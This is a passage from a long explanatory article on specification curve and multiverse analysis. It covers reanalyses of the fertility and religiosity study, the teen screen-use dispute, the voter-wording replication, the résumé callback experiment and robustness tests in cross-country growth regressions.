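Applying these rules left two sets of six specifications. In the set based on the correct causal model, all six estimates were significant and lay between 0.14 and 0.16. They were below 0.20 because the biomarkers are imperfect. In the set that controlled for fatigue, the median estimate was −0.02 and none of the estimates was significant. Del Giudice and Gangestad repeated the analysis on 500 more simulated samples to check that their example was representative.

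This makes it hard to infer selection from extremeness. An honest analyst who understood the causal structure would have reported an effect of about 0.15, and so would a p-hacker who found the same specification by trial and error. That estimate looks suspicious against the full curve, because the median is near zero and fewer than 27% of the specifications give a significant positive effect.

Del Giudice and Gangestad knew the correct causal model because they had written it. Rohrer and colleagues expect uncertain choices to be common in social science, where researchers often don't know what causes what, and they note that analyzing each possibility separately makes more work for authors and readers. Prallon (2026), in *How Robust are Robustness Checks?*, treats each alternative regression as a deliberately biased version of the main one and calculates a "robustness radius" that measures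 how far the alternatives' estimands lie from the main estimand. The calculation allows for chance and for the correlation between regressions.

The objection is weaker when the purpose is criticism. Rohrer and colleagues think it can be sensible to include different estimands if the original researchers might plausibly have tried them. In the sales example, the South's growth doesn't measure how well the North has recovered, but the assistant could easily have reported it if it had been the impressive number. An auditor checking whether somebody selected a result therefore needs the set of specifications that person might have searched, including invalid ones, rather than just the valid set used to judge robustness.

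### Duplicates, small samples and shared errors

Near-duplicate specifications can change a result's place in the curve. The 30% in the sales table is the highest of 30 results, so it is in the top 5%. Suppose someone replaces the start year 2020 with its four quarters, and all four give the same figures. The table now has 48 results, and 30% appears four times, or in 8.3% of them. It is no longer in the top 5%, although nothing about the company has changed. The rule against redundant specifications should prevent this, but someone has to decide when two specifications are too similar. The shuffling test stays valid because the shuffled data are analyzed with the same duplicates, but duplicates can still shift medians and percentages.

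Readers may also mistake the most common result for the most probable one. Rohrer and colleagues cite a survey of multiverse graphics by Hall and colleagues, who call this the "illusion of probability". Hall and colleagues recommend treating any result from a justified specification as possible, even if only one specification produces it. Rohrer and colleagues find this advice logical but doubt that many readers or authors will want to follow it, because it often leaves them without a clear conclusion.

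When statistical power is low, a real effect can look fragile because many analyses fail to detect it. Del Giudice and Gangestad mention a study of social class and generosity in which different exclusion rules left between 114 and 300 people. If the true correlation were .2, about 94% of samples of 300 would show a significant result, but only about 57% of samples of 114. The curve would mix significant and non-significant results even if every specification were estimating the same real effect. Comparing the sizes of the estimates helps more than counting the significant ones, but estimates from small samples vary more and so tend to fall at both ends of the curve. An honest analyst who uses a strict exclusion rule, and so has a smaller sample, is therefore more likely to report an extreme estimate and be suspected of cherry-picking.

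Specifications that share an error can agree and still be wrong. Girardi, Vesely and colleagues (2024), in *Post-Selection Inference in Multiverse Analysis (PIMA)*, simulated data in which the predictor had no effect and left the same confounders out of every specification. Each specification gave a false positive more than 30% of the time instead of 5%, and so did a test that combined them. In another simulation, they included the confounders but reduced each to "high" or "low", a common simplification, and the combined test gave a false positive 18% of the time.

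Selection can also escape notice if researchers delete a condition from the data file before sharing it, because a specification curve can reveal only choices that an auditor can vary.

### A set chosen to dilute or protect a result

Anyone who wants to discredit a finding can include many bad specifications in the analysis. Suppose there are five choices with two options each, and one option is clearly better every time. Then only one of the 32 combinations, or 3%, is fully justified. With three options each, only one of 243 is, or 0.4%. Someone who wants to protect a finding can include only the options that barely change it.

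Del Giudice and Gangestad anticipate the objection that their rules make cherry-picking easier by letting researchers exclude specifications. They reply that researchers must justify every classification with evidence or theory, so readers can inspect the reasons as well as the choices. Rohrer and colleagues are less confident because, without preregistration, researchers could decide which options are equivalent by checking which ones support their result, or leave out a multiverse analysis that doesn't support it. Even honest researchers may choose different sets of specifications, as the rival curves on teenagers and screens show.

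A 2025 dispute in PNAS concerned the same issue. Ganslmeier and Vlandas (2025), in *Estimating the extent and sources of model uncertainty in political science*, calculated about 3.6 billion estimates on four topics. For one topic, the generosity of welfare states, they took 18 explanatory variables from the literature and formed 262,143 sets of controls from them. They also varied the countries, the period, the measure of generosity, the type of standard error and how they adjusted for fixed differences, such as those between countries, which produced 396,360,216 regressions.

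Most of the 18 variables were significant in only 20% to 40% of the estimates, even with a lenient threshold of p < .10, and almost all had many positive and many negative estimates. Results on trust in institutions, which came from a much larger sample, were more stable. The choice of sample and outcome measure mattered more than the choice of controls. Because many of their models might be poor, Ganslmeier and Vlandas tried dropping regressions in which the variable of interest correlated above .5 with a control and, separately, keeping only the best-fitting 10%. Neither changed the results much. They also found that a random sample of the specifications gives nearly the same distribution as the full set, so such checks would require much less computation.

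The sociologist Katrin Auspurg replied that a few thoughtful models test robustness better than billions of regressions. According to her research group's summary, *New PNAS Letter by Prof. Katrin Auspurg* (Quantitative Social Research, 2025), her reanalysis shows that combining options mechanically and selecting models by fit can greatly exaggerate uncertainty. Rohrer and colleagues report that many of the models were no longer justified once she chose a clear estimand, and that those models had produced much of the variation.

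The inflammation example supports her view on using model fit. Fatigue correlates with depression at .65, more strongly than any other variable in those data. Controlling for it therefore improves the fit but ruins the estimate, so keeping the best-fitting models would favour the wrong ones.

Ganslmeier and Vlandas (2025), in *Reply to Auspurg*, answer that researchers don't agree on which models are justified. For example, democracy has three well-known indices, and a theory about welfare states could apply to the members of the OECD (a club of mostly rich countries), the European Union or only Western Europe. They argue that narrowing the set of models first may assume away the disagreement that the analysis should reveal. They also note that more than 65% of the estimates in Auspurg's restricted set, on union membership and social spending, were not significant.

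That is a fair reason not to call the association robust. But it doesn't show whether the estimates contradict one another or are merely imprecise, and the contradictions were the more striking claim in the original article. Del Giudice and Gangestad's example makes Auspurg's main point convincing, at least where researchers know enough to rule models out, but otherwise a narrow set of models can hide real disagreement. An auditor who calls a result extreme therefore has to specify the set of models, because the same estimate could be at the edge of Auspurg's set and in the middle of Ganslmeier and Vlandas's.

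### Adjusting for selection without detecting it

An auditor can also ask whether a result would hold up even if someone had selected it. PIMA, developed by Girardi and colleagues, checks this for statistical significance. A significant result from the original joint test supports the claim that at least one specification contains a real association, but not a claim about any particular one. PIMA also gives each specification its own p-value, adjusted to keep the chance of even one false positive in the whole set at 5%. The adjusted p-value remains valid even if researchers run every specification, look at all the results and report their favourite, as p-hackers do in secret.

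For an ordinary linear regression, the procedure is roughly as follows:

1. In each specification, remove whatever the control variables can predict from both the predictor and the outcome. Multiply the two remainders for each person. If the predictor and the outcome rise together, most of the products are positive.
2. Add up the products and standardise the total to get a score for the specification.
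3. Flip the signs of a random selection of people's products and recalculate the score. Each person's sign must change in the same way in every specification, which preserves the correlation between specifications.
4. Repeat this many times, recording the largest score in any specification each time, regardless of sign. A specification's adjusted p-value is the share of rounds in which this largest score is at least as big as the specification's real score.

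Suppose there is one specification and six people, whose products are 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and −1, for a total of 14. There are 64 ways to assign the signs, and six of them give a total of 14 or more, or −14 or less, so the p-value (ignoring the standardisation) is 6/64, or .09. With more specifications, the test compares the real score with the largest of many flipped scores, which is harder to exceed.

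The simplest alternative is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. For the hurricane data, this would require a p-value below .00003. PIMA is less strict because it accounts for how similar the specifications are. It can also set a lower limit on the share of specifications with a real association.

Girardi and colleagues compared PIMA's overall test with the bootstrap version of the original joint test. They reused Simonsohn and colleagues' simulation set-up, with five proxies for the true cause, and added a confounder that every specification controlled for. They simulated each situation 5,000 times with samples of 100, 250 and 500. When there was no effect, PIMA kept false positives close to 5%. The bootstrap did equally well with linear regression, but gave too few false positives with yes-or-no outcomes and too many in most simulations with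 counts. Without the confounder, Simonsohn and colleagues had found about 5% false positives for counts.

The bootstrap's step of subtracting the estimated effect does not work for yes-or-no outcomes. Logistic regression, the usual model for such outcomes, puts "no" at minus infinity and "yes" at plus infinity, so subtracting an effect changes nothing. The bootstrap therefore failed to detect real effects on yes-or-no outcomes in these simulations. With linear regression, it detected more real effects than PIMA, provided it combined the specifications by Stouffer's method. With counts, it detected about as many as PIMA.

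Girardi and colleagues also applied PIMA to a survey of 2,268 people in Italy about their willingness to be vaccinated against COVID-19. They compared answers from before, during and after the 2020 lockdown, using 81 specifications that differed in how they modelled age and three other variables. After adjustment, the difference between before and after the lockdown was significant in all 81 specifications, and the difference between before and during was significant in none. The difference between during and after was significant in 29, 27 of which modelled the effect of age as a straight line. *Post-Selection Inference for Multiverse Analysis in Mixed-Effects Models (PIMAX)* (2026) extends the method to data in which observations come in groups, such as repeated measurements of the same person.

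The guarantee holds only if the researcher fixes the set of specifications in advance and each one handles confounding properly. Adding or removing specifications after seeing the results can bring the false positives back, and Girardi and colleagues recommend preregistering the set. Padding the set with useless specifications makes real effects harder to detect but doesn't cause false positives. The adjustment corrects p-values but not effect sizes, so a researcher who picks the largest of several significant estimates will still tend to exaggerate the effect.

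Nor does passing the test mean that nobody selected the result, because a p-hacked result can pass if the effect is strong enough.

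## Reanalyses in psychology

Gelman and Loken could only argue about what Durante and colleagues might have done with other data. For their 2016 paper, Steegen and colleagues obtained from Durante the data on the women in her study and ran the analyses that her team could have run on it.

### Fertility, religion and politics

Durante and colleagues ran two studies, with 275 and 502 women. In both, women at a fertile point in their cycle were less religious if they were single and more religious if they were in a relationship. The second study found the same pattern for conservative views on social issues, and for preferring Mitt Romney to Barack Obama when voting or donating.

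Durante and colleagues estimated each woman's cycle day from dates she reported, then sorted the days into high and low fertility. In papers published between 2011 and 2015, Durante and various coauthors used five different rules for this:

| Paper | High-fertility days | Low-fertility days | A woman on day 17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 (the one reanalysed) | 7–14 | 17–25 | Low |
| 2011 | 6–14 | 17–27 | Low |
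| 2012 | 9–17 | 18–25 | High |
| 2014 | 8–14 | 1–7 and 15–28 | Low |
| 2015 | 9–17 | 1–8 and 18–28 | High |

The analysis excludes women whose day falls in neither range. Judging by the published test statistics, the 2013 rule kept about 163 of the 275 women in Study 1.

Steegen and colleagues took their alternatives from Durante's own publications where they could, so that she would probably consider them reasonable. Besides the rule for cycle days, they varied four choices:

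- *The date of the next period*, which determines the cycle day. An analyst can calculate it from the dates of a woman's last two periods or from the cycle length she says is typical. In Study 2, the women also said when they expected it.
- *Relationship status*. One possible answer was "dating or involved with only one partner", which could describe a single woman or one in a relationship. An analyst can count these women as single, as the 2013 paper did, count them as being in a relationship, or leave them out.
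- *Irregular cycles*. An analyst can keep everyone, or keep only women with cycles of 25 to 35 days, using either the calculated or the reported length.
- *Certainty*. An analyst can keep everyone or leave out women who were unsure of their dates.

In Study 1 this makes 5 × 2 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 180 combinations. Some are inconsistent, because they use the calculated cycle length to date a woman's next period and the reported length to decide whether her cycle is irregular, or the reverse. Each mismatch accounts for 5 × 1 × 3 × 1 × 2 = 30 combinations, so removing them leaves 120. Study 2 has a third way to date the next period, which gives 270 combinations, or 210 after removing the same 60.

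| Outcome | Published p-value | Significant specifications |
|---|---|---|
| Religiosity, Study 1 | .012 | 7 of 120 (6%) |
| Religiosity, Study 2 | .004 | 88 of 210 (42%) |
| Fiscal attitudes, Study 2 | Not significant | 8% |
| Social attitudes, Study 2 | .001 | 49% |
| Voting preference, Study 2 | .004 | 46% |
| Donation preference, Study 2 | .002 | 57% |

For religiosity in Study 1 and for fiscal attitudes, the p-values are spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, as they would be on average if fertility made no difference. Steegen and colleagues consider the Study 1 finding too fragile to take seriously.

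The other four outcomes are harder to judge. The result for social attitudes depends mostly on how the women who gave the ambiguous answer about their relationship are classified. Counting them as single almost always gives a significant result, and counting them as in a relationship never does. For religiosity in Study 2, the rule for cycle days also matters. If the ambiguous women are counted as single or excluded, the 2011 and 2013 rules almost always give a significant result and the 2015 rule almost never does. Voting and donations show no clear pattern, and any of the five choices can change whether the result is significant.

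Someone with good reason to prefer one rule can read off the results for that rule and ignore the rest. If there is no such reason, Steegen and colleagues recommend reserving judgment and "deflating" the multiverse, which means reducing the number of defensible options. One way is better measurement, such as a clearer question about relationships, which would remove the three-way choice and cut the combinations from 120 to 40 in Study 1 and from 210 to 70 in Study 2. Better theory about which days are fertile would also help, as would hormone tests, which Durante had used in some other papers. Preregistration doesn't deflate the multiverse, because the other options remain just as reasonable.

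As for selection, the published result for Study 1 is among the 6% of specifications that are significant. The alternatives come from the same researcher's work, so they are probably close to the set she might have searched, but using several rules in different papers doesn't mean that she tried them all on these data. Study 2 is some evidence against selection, because Durante and colleagues processed both data sets in the same way. If they had chosen the rules only to suit Study 1, there would be about a 2.5% chance of a significant result in the same direction in Study 2 without a real effect. This argument fails if they settled on the rules after collecting both sets of data.

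### Teenagers and screens

In a 2017 paper, the psychologist Jean Twenge and colleagues linked a rise in depression among American teenagers to the time they spent on screens. Amy Orben, then a doctoral student at Oxford, criticised the paper in a blog post. She and Andrew Przybylski then ran a specification curve analysis on the same two American surveys and a British one, and published it in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2019. Orben describes the analysis in detail in *Improving Transparency* (2019), a chapter of her thesis.

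The three surveys covered 355,358 young people. The specifications differed in how they measured well-being, how they measured technology use and whether they included a fixed list of control variables. Earlier papers had mixed questions from different questionnaires, so Orben allowed well-being to be measured by the average of any combination of questions. The Youth Risk Behavior Survey has five well-being questions, which make 2⁵ − 1 = 31 combinations. With three measures of technology use, two ways to combine the answers and the option of adding controls, this gives 31 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 372 specifications. The British survey has 24 well-being questions for teenagers and 25 for their parents or carers, which gives about 604 million specifications, of which Orben ran 20,004.

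| Survey | Young people | Specifications | Median association | Medians for some subsets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Youth Risk Behavior Survey (US) | 74,814 | 372 | −.035 | Electronic devices −.071; television −.012 |
| Monitoring the Future (US) | 268,672 | 40,966 | −.005 | Social media −.031; weekend television +.008 |
| Millennium Cohort Study (UK) | 11,872 | 20,004 | −.032 | Social media −.056; without controls −.068; with controls −.005 |

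The associations are in standard deviations, so a median of −.035 means that teenagers whose technology use was one standard deviation higher reported well-being about 0.035 standard deviations lower. None of the 500 bootstrap samples for any survey had a median as large as the real one, so chance is an unlikely explanation. However, technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in well-being. In the Youth Risk Behavior Survey, its association with well-being was only slightly stronger than that of eating potatoes and less than a quarter as strong as that of being bullied. In the British survey, wearing glasses had a stronger negative association than technology use. Orben and Przybylski concluded that the effects were too small to warrant changing policy.

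Orben also located Twenge's 2017 choices on the curves for Monitoring the Future. Twenge and colleagues had measured well-being with a new combination of questions from a depression scale and a self-esteem scale. Their specifications were at the 12th percentile for social media, the 15th and 16th for television, and the 55th for reading news online. Three of the four gave more negative associations than most alternatives, but none was in the most extreme 5%. This is weak evidence of selection, especially since Orben compared only the versions without controls. She did so because Twenge's controls were difficult to reproduce.

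#### The objections and the rival curve

According to the Psychology of Technology Institute's *Teens and Tech*, Twenge and the social psychologist Jonathan Haidt called the 2019 paper "impressive and important". But they argued that it did not separate technology use in general from the heavy social media use, mainly by girls, that worried them.

They set out similar objections to another paper by Orben and Przybylski, based on time-use diaries. Twenge, Blake, Haidt and colleagues (2020), in *Screens, Teens, and Psychological Well-Being*, listed six decisions that they thought had shrunk the association. Three of them also apply to the specification curve:

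- The analysis combined social media with television and other activities that are less likely to be harmful.
- It combined girls with boys, although mental health had worsened much more among girls.
- It controlled for variables such as parents' distress and closeness to parents, which might be mediators or colliders. For example, heavy screen use might upset parents, whose distress then makes the child unhappy. Controlling for distress would remove that part of the effect.

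Twenge and colleagues also objected to relying on correlations, because heavy and light users can differ greatly even when the correlation is small. In the diary data, heavy users of social media were about twice as likely as light users to be depressed, and the relationship was clearest among girls.

Twenge, Haidt and two coauthors criticised the specification curve itself in *Underestimating digital media harm* (2020). Orben and Przybylski's reply in the same issue included a plot comparing technology use with listening to music, which has a much stronger negative association with well-being in Monitoring the Future (a median of −.182 in Orben's thesis). Few people would conclude that music makes teenagers unhappy, since unhappy teenagers may listen to more of it. They may also use more social media.

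In 2022 Twenge, Haidt and colleagues published their own specification curve analysis of the same three surveys. They first reproduced Orben and Przybylski's results using the original settings. They then analysed social media and other activities separately, did the same for girls and boys, removed possible mediators from the controls, and gave each well-being scale equal weight. The last change matters because a scale with more questions or subscales produces more specifications. In the full British set of 604 million specifications, two-thirds come from the parents' questionnaire because it has one more question than the teenagers' questionnaire. Orben's sample of 20,004 specifications avoided this imbalance by taking almost equal numbers from each questionnaire.

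In the reanalysis, the median associations between social media use and mental health for girls ranged from −.11 to −.24, stronger than those between mental health and binge drinking, sexual assault, obesity or hard drug use. When there are no controls, squaring a standardised association gives the share of variation it explains, so these figures correspond to roughly 1% to 6%, compared with at most 0.4% in the original analysis.

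#### Why both curves can be correct

The two teams agree on what the original settings produce, so neither seems to have miscalculated. They mostly estimated different things. Orben and Przybylski's median describes the association between digital technology and well-being among all adolescents, whereas Twenge and Haidt's describes the association between social media and mental health among girls. The overall median can be small even if the association is larger among girls, so it can't show that social media is harmless for them.

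Orben and Twenge have a substantive disagreement about the controls, which make a large difference to the results. In the British survey, adding them moved the median from −.068 to −.005. Orben chose variables that earlier research had linked to children's well-being. She was right to adjust for a bad relationship with parents if it makes teenagers both unhappy and keen to be online, but Twenge is right if screen use damages the relationship. The surveys measured everything at one time, so they can't show which came first. The change in the median also partly reflects a smaller sample, because Orben dropped anyone with missing answers. The median specification without controls included 11,018 people, and the one with controls included 6,566.

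A third team, Semken and Rossell (2022), reanalysed two of the surveys in *Specification Analysis for Technology Use and Teenager Well-Being*. They object to summarising a curve by its median, partly because the median gives equal weight to specifications with and without an important control. In their simplest simulation, a treatment has no effect, but a control variable affects the outcome and is correlated with the treatment. The regression with the control gives an estimate near 0, and the one without it gives about 1. The median is therefore about 0.5, and the joint test was significant in all 100 simulated data sets. Under Simonsohn and colleagues' rules, a researcher would exclude the second regression as invalid, but only if they knew that the control mattered.

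Semken and Rossell also show that the median can hide associations that point in opposite directions. In the British survey, they compared teenagers who used social media for at least seven hours a day with those who didn't use it. The heavy users had 2.72 times the odds of depressive symptoms according to the teenagers' own answers, but about half the odds of serious overall difficulties according to their parents' answers. Averaging the two gives an association close to zero.

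In the Youth Risk Behavior Survey, teenagers who used electronic devices for at least five hours a day had 1.88 times the odds of having thought about suicide, compared with non-users. If 15% of non-users had such thoughts, about 25% of the heaviest users would. Orben's median association for devices in the same survey was −.071. The outcomes are not identical, but this shows how an association can sound negligible or alarming depending on the unit. Semken and Rossell stress that none of this shows causation, since sadness may lead teenagers to use more technology.

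Their alternative method estimates the association for each technology and outcome separately, which avoids averaging opposite associations. It also gives more weight to sets of controls that fit the data better. However, as with fatigue in the inflammation example, a good fit doesn't show that parents' distress belongs among the controls.

#### The dispute since 2022

The argument has since moved towards causation. Odgers (2024), in *The great rewiring*, reviewed Haidt's book *The Anxious Generation* for *Nature* and wrote that the book's claim that technology is causing an epidemic of mental illness was "not supported by science". *Does Social Media Use at One Time Predict Teen Depression*, a post on Haidt's newsletter After Babel, reviewed six studies that followed teenagers over time, which can at least show whether social media use or depression came first. Orben, Dienlin and Przybylski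 (2019) had already published such a study, *Social media's enduring effect on adolescent life satisfaction*. They described the effects as "small at best", but also found that they differed by gender and depended on the method of analysis.

The complaint about combining different groups has continued under the name "blending". Sigaud and colleagues (2025), in *Why three studies by Vuorre and Przybylski should not be used*, accused Matti Vuorre and Przybylski of blending years, ages, countries and technologies in later papers. Przybylski and Vuorre (2025) replied that this misunderstood their work and that, for example, they had not reported results for all years combined. The preprint *Two common practices that minimize evidence of risks* attributes researchers' different conclusions from the same data to blending and the reliance on correlation coefficients. Twenge, Diomino and Rio (2026),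 in *Adolescent life satisfaction and social media use*, a chapter of the *World Happiness Report*, looked at gender differences again, using a 2022 international survey of students.

After seven years, the specification curves have not produced agreement, but they have made it much clearer what the disagreement is about. They provide little evidence about selection, because both teams had taken a public position and already knew the data before choosing their specifications. Preregistering the curves would not have helped much because, as Orben points out, researchers can't convincingly show that they haven't already looked at a public data set.

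### A replication that found nothing

Researchers who try to replicate a finding also make analytic choices, and they may prefer a null result. Bryan, Yeager and O'Brien (2019), in *Replicator degrees of freedom allow publication of misleading failures to replicate*, call the motivated pursuit of null results "null hacking". They argue that replicators have an incentive to do this because failed replications attract more attention than successful ones.

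Their example is a 2011 study in which Bryan and other colleagues reported that people were more likely to vote if a survey just before an election asked them about "being a voter" instead of "voting". The idea is that people want to see themselves as the kind of person who votes. Gerber and colleagues tested this in 2016 with more than 14 times as many people and found no effect. Bryan objected that the new test used primary elections in August 2014, fewer than 10% of which were competitive enough to attract much attention. Gerber and colleagues replied that the different context was unlikely to explain the different result.

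In 2018 Gerber and colleagues published a second test, with 3,078 people. It used more prominent elections, for governor in Louisiana, Mississippi and Kentucky and for mayor in Houston. They again reported no evidence of an effect. Bryan and colleagues reanalysed the data, which Gerber and colleagues had made public.

The original experiments ran the day before the election and before 9 a.m. on election day. The new test ran from three days before the election until the polls closed, so some people took the survey after they had voted. Using only data from the day before the election, Bryan and colleagues found that the noun wording raised turnout by 5.8 percentage points (p = .036). Adjusting for survey firm, gender and race raised the estimate to 6.7 points (p = .017).

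Gerber and colleagues' own regressions included 120 control variables, such as whether each person had voted in 15 earlier elections and the interactions between these voting records and state. The software dropped 25 of the variables because they duplicated others. Bryan and colleagues checked how much the estimated effect changed when they removed each person in turn. In the main regression, 232 people exceeded a common threshold for excessive influence, while nobody did in the simpler regressions.

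They then ran specification curves in two stages. The first included only choices they thought unbiased researchers could reasonably make. The second added choices that they found less defensible but that Gerber and colleagues had made, such as using data from election day.

| Set of specifications | Number | Significant | Median effect on turnout | Joint test, median | Joint test, share significant |
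|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First stage | 270 | 137 (50.7%) | 3.6 points | p = .015 | p = .031 |
| Second stage | 1,200 | 507 (42.2%) | 2.9 points | p = .024 | p = .034 |
| Second stage, one or two days before the election only | 218 | 216 (99.1%) | 4.2 points | p = .008 | p = .010 |

The joint tests shuffle the wording among participants 10,000 times. PNAS later issued a correction to the article, and anyone relying on the exact figures should consult it.

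The second-stage curve is the best evidence here, because it includes the choices that Bryan and colleagues disliked and still favours an effect. But it is less decisive than the table suggests. All the tests are one-sided, so they count only increases in turnout, and the curve doesn't vary this choice. Bryan and colleagues justify it on the grounds that the original finding predicted an increase and that a textbook by Gerber himself recommends one-sided tests for interventions of this kind. Two-sided tests would roughly double the p-values, so the simplest result for the day before the election would have p = .072 and no longer be significant.

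The last row of the table deserves more caution because the data helped to choose which days it covers. The original experiments included no one two days before the election. Bryan and colleagues limited the curve to one and two days before because a machine-learning method had found the effect on those days and little sign of it three days before. They argue that automating the search keeps the researchers' preferences out of it, but the joint test doesn't account for the search, so its p-values are probably too low.

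Bryan and colleagues chose the set of specifications and acknowledge that they are not impartial. Their reanalysis nevertheless shows that Gerber and colleagues' null result was not robust. In every combination of days, the specifications with Gerber and colleagues' exact control variables gave far lower estimates than any others. In the last row, the two specifications with those controls were the only ones of the 218 that weren't significant.

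One would expect an estimate at the very bottom of the curve from someone who had searched for a null result, but also from a team that adjusted for voting history because it seemed sensible in a study of turnout and tried nothing else.

Bryan and colleagues add that preregistration is a weaker safeguard against null hacking than against p-hacking. A replicator can preregister an overly strict threshold or dozens of overlapping controls, and so make a significant result unlikely without looking at any data. This can mislead readers as much as selective reporting does, even though nobody chose among results. They recommend that replicators consult the original researchers before the analysis and include any disputed modeling choices as options in a specification curve.

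## Reanalyses in economics and public statistics

The 30% in the sales example depended on a subgroup (the North), a time window (since 2020) and a baseline (the company's own starting level). Using real data, economists and health researchers have varied the subgroup in a hiring experiment, the time window in research on economic growth, and the baseline in estimates of deaths during the COVID-19 pandemic.

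### Subgroups: names on résumés

In *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) answered real job advertisements with fictitious résumés. They used 18 distinctively Black names, such as Lakisha and Jamal, and 18 others, such as Emily and Greg. Half the names were male. Most employers received four résumés, two strong and two weak. The strong and weak résumés differed in details such as gaps in employment, certificates and foreign languages. Bertrand and Mullainathan concluded that applicants with Black names got fewer calls back and gained less from a better résumé.

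Simonsohn and colleagues reran both findings with 90 specifications, which combine three choices:

- *Regression model (2 options).* They used ordinary linear regression and probit, a model for yes-or-no outcomes.
- *Sample (3 options).* They analysed everyone, men only and women only, because discrimination might affect one sex more than the other.
- *Résumé quality (15 options).* The details that made a résumé stronger varied from one advertisement to the next, so there is no single obvious measure of quality.

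Three of the fifteen measures are simple: whether the experimenters had assigned the résumé to be strong or weak, the number of improvements it contained, and whether that number was above the median. Simonsohn and colleagues derived the other twelve from the callbacks. They used half the data to estimate how much each improvement raised the chance of a callback, used those estimates to score the résumés in the other half, and then swapped the halves. They made the estimates from all names, Black names only or other names only, with or without control variables, and used either the score itself or a split at the median. These choices give 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 measures, and there are 2 × 3 × 15 = 90 specifications in all.

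| | Fewer calls for Black names | Smaller gain from a better résumé |
|---|---|---|
| Median estimate | 3.1 percentage points (p < .002) | 2.0 percentage points (p = .030) |
| Predicted sign | 90 of 90 (p = .125) | 79 of 90 (p = .13) |
| Predicted sign and significant | 85 of 90 (p < .002) | 13 of 90 (p = .162) |

The p-values come from the joint test, with 500 random shuffles of the applicants' names. In the first column, all 90 estimates had the same sign in about a quarter of the shuffled data sets, and because exact ties count as half, the p-value is .125.

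The gap in callbacks is clearly robust to the choice of subgroup. Only five of the 90 results are not significant, so at least 25 of the 30 must be significant for men, for women and for the full sample, and nobody could have produced the finding by choosing a convenient group. However, many of the 90 specifications test this finding in nearly the same way. Bertrand and Mullainathan varied quality independently of race, so changing the measure of quality should hardly affect the average gap between names. For this finding, the set is closer to six specifications, each repeated fifteen times with small differences. Simonsohn and colleagues acknowledge that the set suits the second finding better, and say they used it for both to keep the exposition simple.

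The second finding is much weaker, and whether it passes the joint test depends on how one summarises the curve. The median gives p = .030, while the other two summaries give p > .10. A researcher who calculated all three and reported only the median would be doing the kind of selective reporting that the joint test is meant to prevent.

Bertrand and Mullainathan don't seem to have reached this finding by picking one of the 13 significant specifications. They reported that a better résumé significantly helped applicants with other names but did not significantly help those with Black names. They did not report a test of the difference between the two effects, and Simonsohn and colleagues found that this difference was not significant in either of the paper's own specifications. For example, suppose a better résumé raises callbacks by 2.4 points in one group and 0.6 in the other, each with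 a standard error of 1.1. The first effect is significant (p = .03) and the second is not (p = .59), but the difference of 1.8 points has a standard error of about 1.6 and is not significant (p = .25). An auditor who only checked whether the published estimates were extreme would miss this problem, because each estimate can be typical even when the comparison between them is wrong.

### Time windows: what makes economies grow

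Economists who study why some countries grow faster than others often treat each country as one observation. They regress each country's average growth in income per person over several decades on characteristics such as schooling, investment and religion. Growth theory gives little guidance on which characteristics to include. Sala-i-Martin collected about 60 that had been significant in at least one published regression, and a later survey listed 145. The economist Jenny Minier notes that there may be more candidate characteristics than countries.

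Governments and donors have an interest in whether foreign aid raises growth. *The Anarchy of Numbers* (Roodman, 2004) lists some of the conclusions that economists had drawn from regressions: that aid raises growth in countries with good policies, in countries with good policies that had recently emerged from civil war, in countries outside the tropics, or in all countries but with diminishing returns. Each conclusion depended on whether one term in a regression was statistically significant, and three of the four applied only to a subgroup of countries.

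#### Two standards of robustness

Levine and Renelt's version of extreme bounds analysis tests one characteristic at a time, such as the number of coups. Every regression includes that characteristic and four fixed variables: initial income, investment, secondary schooling and population growth. The analyst then adds every possible combination of up to three more variables from a pool of candidates. Each regression gives an estimate and a range of two standard errors on either side. The lower and upper extreme bounds are the lowest and highest points across all these ranges. If zero lies between them, the characteristic counts as fragile.

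Even the callback finding would fail this test, because five of its 90 specifications were not significant. Adding regressions can widen the bounds but not narrow them, so an analyst who keeps adding them will eventually find almost any result fragile.

In their 1992 article *A sensitivity analysis of cross-country growth regressions*, Levine and Renelt concluded that almost no existing policy indicator had a strong independent relationship with growth. The abstract in the World Bank's data catalogue gives two exceptions: countries that invested a larger share of their income grew faster, and countries that traded more also invested more.

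Sala-i-Martin first applied the extreme bounds test to his own data, and 58 of 59 characteristics failed. The exception was the share of Confucians in the population, which is zero in most countries and mainly identifies the fast-growing economies of East Asia. He then applied his own criterion, the weighted average share of each estimate's probability distribution that lay on one side of zero. A characteristic passed if the average was at least .95 on either side, and 21 of the 59 did. This threshold is fairly lenient for a single characteristic, since it corresponds to a two-sided p-value of .10.

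Some of his results show why the two standards disagree:

| Characteristic | Regressions in which it was significant | Lower and upper extreme bounds | Weighted average share | Unweighted average share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of Confucians | 100% | 0.004 to 0.127 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Income in 1960 | 99.98% | −0.034 to 0.001 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Equipment investment | 99.97% | −0.040 to 0.527 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
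| Revolutions and coups | 2.8% | −0.038 to 0.036 | .995 | .696 |
| Land area | 0.02% | −0.003 to 0.004 | .532 | .539 |

Income in 1960 was significant in all but 7 of 32,509 regressions, and land area was significant in almost none of 30,856. Both variables count as fragile under the extreme bounds test.

Sala-i-Martin's criterion separates these two easily, but it has the opposite weakness. Revolutions and coups passed even though they were significant in fewer than 3% of the regressions, because a few well-fitting regressions received nearly all the weight. His table shows that six of the 21 characteristics that passed would fall below .95 if every regression counted equally, although he mentions only four in the text. He warns that a regression can fit well for a bad reason, such as including a variable that growth itself causes.

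The results also depend on what the regressions hold constant. When Sala-i-Martin added average investment to every regression, revolutions and wars no longer passed. He suggests that they slow growth by discouraging investment. Estimating the total effect of war on growth therefore requires leaving investment out, while estimating its effect apart from investment requires including it. Because these are different estimands, averaging over both kinds of regression would estimate neither.

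Hoover and Perez (2000), in *Truth and Robustness in Cross-Country Growth Regressions*, compared the two standards on simulated data for which they knew the true determinants of growth. Levine and Renelt's method rarely gave false positives but hardly ever detected a real determinant. Sala-i-Martin's method detected most real determinants but also accepted many false ones. A third method starts from a regression with all the candidate variables and uses statistical tests to remove variables step by step. It detected most real determinants while keeping false positives close to the intended rate. Hendry and Krolzig (2004), in *We Ran One Regression*, argued for the same method using real data, and reported reaching their final model within 15 minutes of receiving the data set.

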